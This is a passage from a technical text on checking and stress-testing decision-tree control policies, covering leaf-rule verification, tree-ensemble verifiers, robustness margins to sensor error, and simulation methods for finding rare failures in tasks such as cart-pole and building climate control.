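An, Ding and Du (2024), in *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, applied the leaf-by-leaf check to decision trees of realistic size, which they distilled to control heating and cooling in a simulated five-zone building. Their teacher was a planner that tries random sequences of settings on a learned model of the building and uses the first setting of the best sequence. Its choices were erratic. At one time of day, under identical weather, it chose the highest heating setting (22 °C) and the lowest (15 °C) with a probability of more than 10% each. An and colleagues therefore ran the planner repeatedly for each state, took its most frequent choice as the label, and fitted a tree with CART. Agreement with a single run of such a teacher would be weak evidence that a rule is sensible.

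They set three requirements. If a zone is warmer than the comfort range, the setpoint (the temperature that the system aims for) must be below the current temperature. If the zone is too cold, the setpoint must be above it. These fix only the direction, because a strong correction could overshoot before the next decision 15 minutes later. The third requirement applies when the zone is already comfortable: the probability that it stays comfortable must exceed a limit chosen by the building manager. This one involves the weather, so An and colleagues estimated it by sampling, and got 94.6% for Pittsburgh and 95.1% for Tucson. They checked the other two leaf by leaf:

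| | Pittsburgh | Tucson |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf rules in the tree | 599 | 1,646 |
| Rules that failed for zones that were too warm | 0 | 0 |
| Rules that failed for zones that were too cold | 0 | 88 |

In Tucson, 5.3% of the rules had a setpoint no higher than the current temperature of a zone that was already too cold. A rule may cover states that come up every day or almost never, so this figure doesn't measure how often the policy would make the mistake. The checking algorithm corrects the rules that fail by changing their setpoint to the middle of the comfort range.

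The true number of faulty rules might be higher because the algorithm, as printed, examines a leaf only if its box lies entirely outside the comfort range. The winter range starts at 20 °C, so a leaf that covers 19 to 21 °C and sets a target of 18 °C would not be examined, even though it leaves a zone at 19.5 °C unheated. Elsewhere, An and colleagues describe the step as finding every leaf that can apply to an uncomfortable zone, which would catch this case. Step 3 of the procedure therefore looks for any leaf whose box overlaps temperatures outside the comfort range.

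The trees also did well as controllers. In a simulated January, they saved 149.6 kWh in Pittsburgh and 71.8 kWh in Tucson compared with the building's standard controller. The best earlier learning-based method saved 129.6 and 32.5 kWh. An and colleagues report a 68.4% improvement in savings over that method, which is roughly the average of the two cities' percentages. The improvement in total savings across both cities is 37%. Comfort improved by 14.8% on average. They compared the corrected trees with other controllers but not with the uncorrected trees, so the figures do not show what difference the 88 corrections made.

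Later work on decision trees for heating control does not always report such checks among its main results. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* compares trees by their average daily reward over 14 test days and by their number of nodes. A tree with a rule that leaves a cold room unheated could score well on both measures if the test days were mild.

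### Checking many trees together

Some models add up or average the outputs of many trees, because such a *tree ensemble* usually predicts better than one tree. An ensemble is harder to check because each state falls into one leaf of every tree, and the output is constant only where those leaves' boxes overlap. With 25 trees of depth 10, there could be 2²⁵⁰ combinations of leaves, far too many to check one by one.

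Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, built VoTE (Verifier of Tree Ensembles) for this problem. The user supplies the ensemble, a box for the operating range, and a small program, called a property checker, that encodes the requirement. VoTE goes through the trees one at a time, intersecting their boxes. If one tree's leaf requires x ≤ 0 and another's requires x > 5, no state can reach both, so VoTE drops every combination of leaves that contains them. It passes each remaining box and its output to the property checker. At the first violation, it stops and returns that box and output as a counterexample.

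VoTE can sometimes skip checking the combinations of leaves by first computing an interval that is certain to contain the ensemble's output. The interval runs from the sum of the trees' smallest leaf values to the sum of their largest. If every value in it is acceptable, the requirement holds. If not, the requirement may still hold, because the extreme leaves might never apply to the same state. In that case, a newer version of VoTE, described in *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2021), splits the region along the leaves of one tree and tries again on each part.

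How well this works depends on how often the trees test the same variables. On a task with six inputs, VoTE could handle 25 trees of depth 20. In *Formal Verification of Random Forests in Safety-Critical Applications*, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani ran an earlier version of the tool on images of handwritten digits, which have 784 inputs. Different trees mostly test different pixels, so few combinations can be ruled out, and the full enumeration for just five trees of depth 10 was unfinished when the researchers stopped it after 72 hours.

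Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's most informative test of VoTE used an early prototype of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The prototype takes inputs such as speed and distance and gives one of five instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Other researchers had already written ten requirements for it. For example, if the aircraft are far apart vertically and the last instruction was a weak left turn, the next must be either a weak left turn or "clear of conflict". The prototype consists of 45 neural networks, each for a different part of the input space. For each network, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani drew two million samples, replaced every sample that broke a requirement, and trained an ensemble of 200 trees on half of the data.

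All the ensembles had an accuracy above 95% on the other half. Not every requirement applied to every ensemble, which left 175 pairs of requirement and ensemble to check. VoTE found violations in seven. Clean training data was not enough to make the models comply, because the requirements also apply to all the states between the samples. Most checks took about a second per ensemble, but the one about weak left turns took more than ten minutes. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani call the ten requirements "mere sanity checks" that fall well short of a complete safety argument.

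### Faults that no requirement covers

A steel-rolling program can be proved safe and still control the process badly. Siboni and colleagues proved that all 174 programs meet the three safety requirements. They did so by showing that every action the simulator permits meets the requirements, so the proof reveals little about how any particular program decides. They then ran the best-scoring program on 42 new cases, and in five it never finished the job.

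In one of these cases, the slab was 5.400015 mm thick and the target was 2 mm. The simulator allowed a pass of up to 3.4 mm, which was 0.000015 mm too little to finish. The program therefore skipped its finishing rule and output a 0.5 mm pass instead. The simulator ignores passes below 1 mm, so nothing changed, and the program repeated the same output until the episode ended. It never broke a safety requirement, because doing nothing satisfies all three.

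Siboni and colleagues point out that one more requirement would have caught this: if at least 1 mm remains and a 1 mm pass is allowed, ask for at least 1 mm. The fault shows up only over a whole run, but the requirement concerns a single decision, so checking it needs no simulation. Someone has to think of the requirement first, though, and Kohler and colleagues call the design of queries that cover all risks an open problem. Checklists help somewhat. Leveson's *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems* describes one for finding missing or ambiguous requirements, which grew from 26 criteria in the mid-1980s to more than 60.

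The checker can be wrong too. Siboni and colleagues found that their tool had "proved" for 63 programs, including the best one, that a thicker slab never gets a smaller reduction. When the tool met code it could not translate, it kept using an outdated value, so it analysed the best program as if its reduction were always zero. With a target of 5 mm, that program's reduction actually drops from 2 mm at a thickness of 7.00 mm to 0.7 mm at 7.05 mm. None of the 207 test inputs revealed this. After the repair, the tool could not prove the requirement for any of the 174 programs. One easy precaution is to test a checker on a rule with a known fault before trusting it, such as the five-node tree with requirement B.

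## Measuring how input errors change a rule's decision

The checks on single rules assume the state is known exactly, but a real controller only has readings of it, and a small error in them can reverse the direction of a push. The smallest error that changes a tree's action is easy to compute exactly. Determining how much that change harms performance takes more work, because the effect depends on the system as well as the rules.

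### The distance to a different action

Suppose each variable in a reading can be off by up to ε in either direction, and all of them can be off at once. Bastani and colleagues call a policy ε-robust at a state if no such error changes its action there. The *robustness margin* at a state is the size of the smallest error that changes the action.

With single-variable tests, the margin needs only a little arithmetic. Each leaf's box has a lower bound lᵢ and an upper bound uᵢ for every variable i, and an open side counts as an infinite bound. To bring a state s into the box, variable i has to change by its shortfall:

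dᵢ = max(lᵢ − sᵢ, sᵢ − uᵢ, 0)

Each variable can change by up to ε independently of the others, so s can reach the box once ε is at least the largest shortfall dᵢ. This largest dᵢ is the distance from s to the box. The margin is the smallest such distance over all leaves whose action differs from the current one.

Bastani and colleagues find the same distance with a linear program for each leaf. As printed, the program maximizes ε, which has no upper limit because a larger error can always reach the leaf too. Finding the nearest point requires minimizing ε.

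In the five-node cart-pole tree, rule 3 applies at an angle of 0.010 radians and an angular velocity of −0.150 radians per second. It pushes right, while the other two rules push left. Rule 1 applies instead if the angle falls by 0.024, to −0.014, and rule 2 applies if the angular velocity falls by 0.051, to −0.201. The margin is the smaller of these two changes, 0.024, which suggests that the decision is more sensitive to errors in the angle.

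### Margins in units of sensor error

That comparison is misleading because it sets radians against radians per second. A more useful margin divides each shortfall by the typical error of the sensor before taking the largest. The sensor errors here are invented:

| Rule that would take over | Change needed | Typical error | Change in error widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | angle falls by 0.024 | 0.002 | 12 |
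| 2 | angular velocity falls by 0.051 | 0.03 | 1.7 |

Velocity errors are now clearly more likely than angle errors to flip the decision. If the errors are normally distributed with the typical error as the standard deviation, the angle reading will practically never cause a flip, but the velocity reading will cause one about 4.5% of the time. At 50 readings per second, that would be about two wrong pushes a second if the pole stayed in this state.

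Many controllers have no velocity sensor and compute the velocity from the last two angle readings, which can give a poor velocity even when the angle sensor is excellent. With independent angle errors of 0.002 radians and readings 0.02 seconds apart, the typical velocity error is about 0.14 radians per second. The velocity at which the decision flips is then only 0.36 times this error away, and about 36% of readings flip it.

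### Margins in Pong and in tree ensembles

In 2018, Bastani and colleagues tested their 769-node Pong tree at five random states. They found margins from 0.5 to 2.8, taking just under 2.9 seconds per state. These margins also mix units, because the inputs include the ball's position and velocity as well as the paddle's acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

For comparison, they ran Reluplex, a tool that verifies neural networks, on the same five states. It took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on the first four and had not finished the fifth after an hour. It located the margin to within 0.1, compared with 0.00001 for the tree. But the network it verified was trained separately and was not the tree's teacher, so the test can't show whether distillation made the policy more or less sensitive. Reluplex dates from 2017, so its times are a poor guide to current network verifiers.

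Computing a margin is a solved problem for a single tree whose tests each use one variable. The Pong tree has 385 leaves and seven inputs, so the shortfall formula needs fewer than 2,700 small calculations.

Tree ensembles are harder to analyze because each prediction combines leaves from several trees. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026), which concerns ground movement, reviews the main approaches, including one sensitivity tool that scales to 800 trees. Other recent work, such as *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026), tries to measure an ensemble's overall sensitivity.

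Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, compared eight ways of training ensembles on six datasets. They measured *adversarial accuracy*, which they define as the share of samples whose predicted label stays the same under every input change up to a set size. On a fraud-detection dataset, an ordinary random forest had an accuracy of 77%, but its adversarial accuracy was only 10% for input changes of about 0.00015. The Groot method, which accounts for possible input changes when choosing each threshold, kept the accuracy at 77% and raised the adversarial accuracy to 76%. It took 2.5 seconds to train, compared with 0.3 seconds for the random forest.

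Verification time grew exponentially or nearly exponentially with both the depth and the number of trees, and forests trained with Groot took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train. On the larger datasets, deeper forests also tended to be less robust. None of the datasets involves control, so the study doesn't show whether robust training would help a distilled policy.

### Neighbouring states in a grid world

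A margin makes sense only if an input can be slightly wrong. Some inputs are categories, such as which of several places a passenger is waiting at, and no category is slightly different from another. In *STACHE*, Elashkin and Grumberg (2025) measure sensitivity in tasks with such inputs by counting changes. Moving a coordinate by one cell counts as one change, and so does replacing one category with another.

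The search starts from a given state and computes the policy's action in every state one change away. It continues outward from the states where the action stays the same and stops at those where it differs. The connected states with the same action form the *robustness region*. The nearest states with a different action are the *minimal counterfactuals*, and they show which fact would have changed the decision.

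They tried this on Taxi, a game in which a taxi on a small grid picks up a passenger and drives to a destination, with copies of a policy saved at different points in training:

| Situation | Training | Action chosen | Size of region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi is at the passenger | none | north, into a wall | 9 |
| Taxi is at the passenger | half | pick up | 3 |
| Taxi is at the passenger | full | pick up | 3 |
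| Taxi must drive to the passenger | half | north, the wrong way | 1 |
| Taxi must drive to the passenger | full | south | 125 |

The region has only three states because a pickup works only where the passenger is, so the action should change as soon as the taxi or the passenger moves. The three states differ only in the destination, the one thing that can vary without affecting the decision. When the taxi has to drive, by contrast, heading south makes sense from many places. The same tool found a more suspicious case in MiniGrid, a navigation game, where a trained agent moved forward in one state but did something else after almost any change, giving a region of only two states.

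The search needs only the policy's outputs, so it can compare a tree with its teacher around the same state. Its running time grows with the size of the region, though a shorter version can stop once it finds the nearest counterfactuals. Some of the states it visits may never occur in play, and the results depend on which variables the user chooses to describe a state.

### Stable mistakes and harmless flips

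A decision can be wrong even when its region or margin is large. The untrained taxi's drive into the wall was more stable than the correct pickup. The one-leaf tree for Ms. Pac-Man has an infinite margin in every state because it can only choose one action. Gerlach and colleagues found a similar problem with classifiers, which can look robust by mostly predicting the most common class.

The cart-pole tree's questionable decision to push left when the pole leans left but is swinging fast to the right is also stable. At a lean of 0.1 radians, its margin is 0.086, more than three times the margin in the worked example. A larger margin would only mean that it takes a larger input error to change the decision.

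Small margins are unavoidable because any tree with at least two actions has states right beside a threshold, so its smallest margin over all states is zero. Their importance depends on how often the system visits such states and how much a changed decision worsens the outcome there.

When an input error flips the action in state s, the loss is Q(s, a) − Q(s, b), where a is the action for the true state and b is the action for the wrong reading. The expected loss is this difference times the probability of the flip. In the earlier made-up numbers, a wrong push loses 2 points when the pole is calm and 398 when it is about to fall. If input errors flip the action in 4.5% of calm readings, the expected loss is 0.09 points per reading. If they flip it in 0.1% of readings when the pole is about to fall, the expected loss is about 0.4 points, so the rarer flip is more important to fix.

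The cost can also be negative, since a wrong reading may happen to correct a wrong rule.

With more than two actions, the margin itself can account for how harmful a changed action would be. It is then the distance from a given state to the nearest leaf whose action would reduce the return by more than a tolerable amount. In Pong, a flip from "up" to "stay" might do no harm while "down" loses the point, so this margin excludes the "stay" leaves.

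Costs taken from the teacher's Q-function may be much too low, because they leave out the tree's later mistakes and any further sensor errors.

### Feeding wrong readings to a running system

To see what repeated errors do, a tester has to put them into the closed loop. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, describe the standard set-up for neural networks, and it works for trees as well:

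1. The simulator holds the true state.
2. Something alters the reading, by at most ε in each variable.
3. The policy chooses an action from the altered reading.
4. The system moves on from the true state, and the reward depends on the true state too.

The difference in average return with and without step 2 shows how much the errors reduce performance. Altering the simulator's state itself would be a different test, equivalent to pushing the cart.

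Random errors are the easiest to add, but they can make a policy look safer than it is because they often cancel out. A constant offset doesn't cancel out. If the angle sensor always reads 0.005 radians too high, the tree will balance the pole about 0.005 radians further left. By the earlier estimate, that much lean is enough to carry the cart to the edge of the track within an episode, even though the offset is only about a fifth of the margin in the worked example.

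Some sensor offsets do not lower a rule's score. *BASIL* (2025), which describes a method for evolving short rules, gives a cart-pole policy that pushes right if the angle is above −0.02 and the angular velocity is above −0.30, and otherwise pushes left. The five-node tree would behave the same way if its sensors read 0.006 radians and 0.099 radians per second too high. The *BASIL* policy earned the full 500 points in its test episodes.

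A *worst-case adversary* picks the allowed error that does the most damage. Several of the attacks that Pedley and colleagues use on networks follow a gradient, making many small changes to the input that each shift the output slightly. These attacks fail on a tree because its output stays constant until the input crosses a threshold. Instead, the tester can simply draw a box of size ε around the true state, list the leaves that overlap it, and note their actions. The adversary can force only these actions, so it picks the one with the lowest Q-value.

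Picking the worst action at each step can still miss the worst sequence, because a small loss now may set up a large one later. The tester can search for such sequences by training the adversary with reinforcement learning. In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), the adversary sees the true state, chooses the false reading, and receives the policy's reward with the sign reversed. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes an earlier method in which the adversary first chooses an action, then finds an input error that misleads the policy into taking it. With a tree, the adversary only has to learn which action to choose, because the shortfall formula gives the error.

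Any failure a trained adversary finds is a real counterexample, but it might find none simply because it was poorly trained. Ruling out failure therefore requires a proof that covers all inputs in the closed loop. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) belongs to a line of work that seeks guaranteed minimum performance under adversarial input errors.

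Pedley and colleagues also prove a limit on how much an adversary can reduce the return. The version they use for pruning networks doesn't cover trees, because it assumes that a small input change shifts the action probabilities only slightly. Their more general limit covers trees, for which it equals a constant multiplied by the share of visited states whose margin is below ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each step's reward counts 1% less than the one before, the constant is about 19,800, while the total return can't exceed 100. The limit is therefore useful only if fewer than about 0.5% of visited states have a margin below ε.

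### Switching back and forth at a threshold

A tree can also switch actions repeatedly with perfect sensors. Suppose the pole leans slightly right and swings left at just under 0.201 radians per second. Rule 3 pushes the cart right, which makes the pole swing left faster and takes it past the threshold. Rule 2 then pushes the cart left, which slows the swing until rule 3 applies again. In the standard version of the task, one push of 0.02 seconds changes the angular velocity by roughly 0.3 radians per second, so the action can change at almost every reading. Engineers call this rapid switching *chatter*.

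Some switching is inevitable on the cart because the controller can only push at full force to the left or right. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026) is more revealing because its teacher, a network controlling a similar pendulum, could push gently, using any force between −3 and 3 units. Al-Tamari and Kadour added noise to the teacher's actions while recording it, so that the data would include recoveries from near-falls. They then fitted a tree with a maximum depth of 7, in which each leaf outputs one fixed force.

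Like the teacher, the tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test episodes. But the teacher made small, smooth corrections, while the tree rapidly switched the direction of the force, and the pole swung between two angles instead of settling near the vertical. The return doesn't reflect these differences. Al-Tamari and Kadour warn that such rapid switching could cause severe wear on real hardware.

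Some of their stronger claims are unsupported or inconsistent. They list switching frequency as a measure but give no figure for it. They report a swing of about ±0.5 radians even though an episode fails beyond ±0.209, so one of those numbers or its unit must be wrong. They also call the result a mathematical proof that the motion stays within bounds, but 50 successful runs cannot prove that.

The study's tree also needs a different margin formula because one of its inputs is "pole urgency", the angle plus a constant K times the angular velocity. A test on urgency cuts the state space diagonally, so the leaves are not boxes in angle and velocity. If the urgency is a distance g from a threshold, errors of g/(1 + K) in both angle and velocity are enough to reach it when both push the urgency toward the threshold. A leaf with several such tests requires a linear program like the one Bastani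 and colleagues use.

Chatter makes small input errors matter more, because the system keeps returning to states near a threshold. Even rounding errors can matter there. König and colleagues checked cart-pole trees before and after pruning that leaves every action unchanged. They could prove safety for an average of 64.1 steps before pruning and 63.5 after, and they attributed the difference to rounding errors near the splits.

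Al-Tamari and Kadour suggest smoothing the tree's output with a low-pass filter, which damps rapid changes, but they didn't test one. A filter also delays the response, so a push may come too late to keep the pole from falling. Another common remedy is to use two thresholds, as a thermostat does, so the action changes at one value and changes back only at another. With either remedy, the controller's action depends on earlier outputs as well as the current reading, so the leaf rules no longer describe it completely and the closed-loop tests have to be repeated.

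## Finding rare and critical states by simulation

Closed-loop tests reveal only the failures that occur during them. Some trees fail from so few starting states that an ordinary test is almost certain to miss the failures. König and colleagues found such a tree when they audited high-scoring cart-pole policies.

### Six trees with nearly perfect scores

The audit covered 21 trees extracted with VIPER and 32 policies trained with SYMPOL, which learns a tree by reinforcement learning without a teacher. From each group, König and colleagues picked three trees that averaged at least 490 of 500 points over 30 episodes. They then tried to prove that each of the six keeps the pole and the cart within their limits for 200 steps, by computing which states the closed loop can enter from the start region. They couldn't prove this for any of the six, and for one tree the proof covered only the first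 27 steps.

Such a proof can fail even if the tree is safe, because the computed set may include states that never occur. König and colleagues therefore also ran the VIPER trees from 100 million random starts. Twenty of the 21 trees each dropped the pole or left the track before step 200 in at least one run. Only three of the 21 averaged 490 points or more, so most of the trees that failed already had lower scores.

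Of the three high-scoring trees, those of depth 3 and depth 10 both had failing runs, but the deeper one failed in only 12 of the 100 million runs. The third, of depth 9, must be the one tree with no failing run. It has neither a proof nor a counterexample, so nobody knows whether it is safe.

This version of cart-pole has no randomness, so a given start either always fails or never does. For the depth-10 tree, the failing starts fill about 0.000012% of the start region. Because the region has four dimensions, if the failing starts formed a single block with the same proportions as the region, the block would still be about 1/54 as wide in each variable, which is 0.0019 radians (a tenth of a degree) for the angle.

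The average return can't show a problem this rare. If each failing run loses 350 points, the failures lower the average by about 0.00004 points.

### How many runs are enough

If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, then n runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For the depth-10 tree, p is about 12 in 100 million:

| Test episodes | Chance of seeing at least one failure |
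|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.012% |
| 1 million | 11% |
| 10 million | 70% |
| 25 million | 95% |

The failure rate is uncertain because it is estimated from only 12 failures. The 95% confidence interval is about 6 to 21 failures per 100 million episodes, so a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure could take from 14 million to 48 million episodes.

The same formula shows what a clean test is worth. Suppose n runs produce no failure. A failure rate p is hard to believe if it would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time, that is, if (1 − p)ⁿ < 0.05. For small p, the logarithm of the left side is about −np, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is

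p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If 1,000 runs produce no failures, the failure rate is at most 0.3% with 95% confidence. For the depth-9 tree, 100 million runs without a failure give an upper bound of 3 in 100 million at the same confidence level.

The bound holds only for starting states drawn the same way as those in the test. König and colleagues drew all four starting values between −0.05 and 0.05, so their runs give no bound for a pole released at 0.1 radians. They also looked only for failures before step 200, so the bound does not cover failures between steps 200 and 500.

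Choosing among several trees weakens the bound too. If 21 trees each fail in 0.3% of runs, each has a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 runs without a failure, so on average about one of them will. Someone who tests all 21 and keeps the one that had no failures has learned very little about it, and needs fresh runs to test it properly.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) reports the same problem in a neural network that keeps a simulated humanoid standing. The humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes. It takes about 330,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing a fall, more than the 300,000 used to train the network. When 50 versions of the network were compared by random testing, 36 had no falls, so the test could not rank them.

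Cart-pole takes so little compute that it can be simulated 100 million times, and a small tree chooses an action almost instantly. Detailed traffic or power-grid simulators are usually too slow to run that many times, so testers have to focus their runs on states where failures are more likely.

### Ranking states by what a wrong action costs

VIPER's sampling weight, V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), already gives such a ranking. But the teacher learned its values from the states it visited, and a search for rare failures mostly targets other states.

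Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a network's value estimates in Amidar, a maze game in which the player scores by walking along line segments and must avoid enemies. In the network's usual games, its estimates were slightly off in both directions. They then put the network into states it would not normally reach, for example by making 10 or 20 random moves or having it take over a game that a person had started. They also made small changes that never occur in the game, such as marking a few segments as already walked. In all these states, the network overestimated its future score. Marking just one segment as walked at the start reduced its score to about a tenth of its usual level, even though the maze was then closer to completion.

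If the network overestimates every action's value by 50 points, the error cancels in V − Q and the ranking doesn't change. The ranking goes wrong if the network doesn't lower the value of an action that has become dangerous. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) suggests that this can happen. It reports that a Q-function gave similar values to familiar states and to states with new combinations of objects, as if it had memorised the values. A network that takes four numbers as input may be less prone to this error than one that takes a screen image, but its values still need checking.

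Simulation can replace the teacher's values. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, define the criticality of a moment as the average reward lost if the next n actions are random. They estimate it as follows:

1. Run the policy up to step t and save the simulator's state.
2. Let the policy continue for h steps and record the reward.
3. Return to the saved state, take n random actions, let the policy continue, and record the reward over the same h steps.
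4. Repeat step 3 many times and subtract the average from the result of step 2.

If each reward is discounted by a factor γ relative to the one before, stopping a simulation after h steps leaves out roughly γʰ of the loss. With γ = 0.99, 459 steps keep this error to about 1%.

If the policy in these steps is the tree, the estimate also reflects how well the tree recovers from a mistake, which VIPER's weight does not. Averaging over random actions can understate how critical a state is. If one action in six is fatal and the others are harmless, a single random action loses only a sixth of the reward on average. With so few actions, the tester can try each one and keep the worst result.

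Measuring criticality this way takes too long while a system is running, so Grushin and colleagues also related it to quick estimates from the network's outputs. From these they derived a safety margin, the number of random actions the agent can take before it is likely to lose more than a set amount. In the shooting game Beamrider, 47% of one agent's losses occurred in the 5% of moments with the smallest margins, so a reviewer who looked only at those moments would miss just over half of the losses.

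A completely random action may be an unrealistic mistake for a robot with continuous movements, so Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, measure the damage from small errors. They freeze the policy and train an adversary that can alter each action slightly and is rewarded when the task fails. A second network learns how likely failure is after a given action, and a state's score is how much the adversary's change increases that likelihood. In a task where a robot picks up a hammer, the score was highest just before the grasp, when the gripper lines up with the handle. Rankings based on ordinary Q-values missed this moment. These rankings average over all possible actions, including unrealistic ones, so they need a Q-function that is accurate everywhere.

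This method suits trees whose leaves output a force or a speed. In the five-node cart-pole tree, an action can't be slightly wrong.

Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, do without learned values altogether. They require a model of the system with a finite number of states and known transition probabilities, and proceed in rounds:

1. For each state and action, compute the highest probability of staying safe that any policy could still achieve after that action.
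2. Rank each state by the difference between its best and worst action.
3. Look up the tested policy's action in the top-ranked states, and delete all other actions there from the model.
4. Recompute the probabilities and repeat.

Alongside this optimistic figure, they compute a pessimistic one by assuming the worst action wherever the policy's choice is still unknown. If even the pessimistic figure is high enough, the state is safe no matter what the policy does elsewhere.

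In a small grid world with lava and slippery tiles, 33 lookups were enough to classify all 196 states, 145 as safe and 51 as unsafe. Choosing states at random required looking up almost every one. The tested network had always started from the same cell during training. Another network, trained from random starting cells, was safe in every state where safety was possible.

Looking up an action in a tree takes very little computation, so saving lookups matters less. The ranking is still useful because a reviewer can use it to decide which of 4,200 leaf rules to read first. A continuous system such as the cart first has to be divided into a finite number of cells, and the verdicts then hold for that simplified model.

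### Starting episodes in critical states

Once testers have a list of critical states, they can start episodes there instead of waiting for the system to reach them. In many simulators this only means setting a few variables. But the system may be unable to recover from some of these states whatever the tree does, such as when a pole is about to hit its limit at high speed, and testers learn nothing about the tree from those failures.

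Tappler and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, avoid starting tests from states where failure is already unavoidable by first finding a route that completes the task. They tested networks that play Super Mario Bros. A depth-first search tries one action after another, backing up to try a different action whenever Mario dies, until it reaches the end of the level. At some states along the successful route, the search had to back out of another branch. These are the *boundary states*, where one action leads to certain failure but another leads to the goal.

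If the game is partly random, the search has to repeat each action to find its possible outcomes. The number of repeats follows from the same formula as the rule of three. For a 90% chance of seeing an outcome of probability 0.1 at least once, the search needs log(1 − 0.9)/log(1 − 0.1) repeats, which rounds up to 22.

Tappler and colleagues tested each policy by replaying the recorded actions up to a boundary state and then giving the policy control for 40 steps. They ran this test ten times for each state. A network that could only run and jump to the right died in about 10% of the tests, and one with a larger set of actions died in about 38%. Starting a few steps before or after each boundary state exposed more failures. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, while training took several days on a cluster.

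Across all networks and training stages, higher reward mostly went with fewer deaths (correlation −0.7). But among the networks with little training, the safest one earned the lowest reward.

These percentages leave out how often the policy reaches a boundary state, so they aren't failure rates for normal play. The search also follows a single route. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) points out that it can miss dangers that aren't near that route.

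### Importance sampling

Testers can concentrate on dangerous starts and still estimate how often the policy fails in normal use. They draw the starts from a distribution q that favours dangerous ones, and then correct for this with a weight. If p(x) is the normal probability density of start x, the estimated failure rate after n runs is

P̂ = (1/n) Σ [p(xₜ)/q(xₜ)] · cₜ,

where cₜ is 1 if run t failed and 0 if it didn't. This is called *importance sampling*. On average it gives the correct rate, provided that q never excludes a start that can fail.

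Suppose a tester suspects failures in a corner that makes up 1% of the cart-pole start region, and draws half of 10,000 starts from it. Starts in the corner are 50 times as common as normal, so each has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. Starts elsewhere have a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If six runs from the corner fail and no others do, the estimated failure rate is 6 × 0.02/10,000, or 12 failures per million runs. Ordinary testing with 10,000 runs would most likely have found no failures.

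If one run from outside the corner had also failed, it would have added 198 per million to the estimate, making it more than 17 times as large. So when the tester has overlooked a kind of failure, an estimate from importance sampling is usually too low and occasionally far too high.

Uesato and colleagues derive the best choice of q, which is proportional to p(x)·√f(x), where f(x) is the probability of failure from start x. A rough guess at f is enough, even though f is what the tester wants to find out. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as q covers every failure.

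They learned f from earlier versions of the same network, which were worse and failed more often. A predictor trained on these failures then picked the starts that looked most dangerous. The table gives the median number of episodes until the first failure for five networks per task:

| Task | Random starts | Predicted dangerous starts |
|---|---|---|
| Driving a simulated car | 1,000 | 5 |
| Keeping the humanoid upright | 110,000 | 33 |

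For the humanoid, this cut the search from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000.

A simpler method, which replays the starting states that caused failures during training, often worked well too. But one humanoid network had learned to handle all of those states and still failed from others.

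One could train a failure predictor for the final tree on the failures of trees from VIPER's early rounds. This works only if the early trees fail in similar states to the final one, which is less certain for trees than for successive versions of one network, because a tree refitted from scratch may have very different thresholds.

### Adaptive stress testing

So far the search has varied only the start. In real systems, things also go wrong along the way, such as sensor errors and gusts of wind. *Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely series of disturbances that ends in failure. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

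maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) subject to sₜ ∈ E,

where E is the set of failure states and the a's are the disturbances that the search chooses, not the policy's actions.

Reinforcement learning can find the most likely failure if the learner controls the disturbances instead of the system being tested. At each step, the learner picks a disturbance and receives the logarithm of its probability as a reward, which penalizes unlikely disturbances more than likely ones. It also receives a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the run with the highest total reward is the most likely failure.

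When sensor errors are normally distributed, the penalty for an error is half the square of its size in standard deviations. One error of three standard deviations has the same penalty as nine errors of one standard deviation, 4.5 in total. The search can therefore find a run of small errors in the same direction that together make the pole fall.

Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied the method to a prototype aircraft collision warning system, searching for the most likely paths to a near miss. An extension looks for situations in which one system fails and another doesn't. Lee intended it for comparing a new version of a system with an old one, but it would work equally well for comparing a tree with its teacher. It would find the failures that distillation introduced, where a disturbance causes the tree to fail but not the teacher.

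In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures than tree search did, and with less computation. But the likeliest failure may not be worth knowing about. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report that adaptive stress testing tends to find accidents that no driver could avoid, and to find the same type repeatedly. When they added knowledge about driving to the learner's reward, the search found a wider range of failures.

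### Search-based testing and fuzzing

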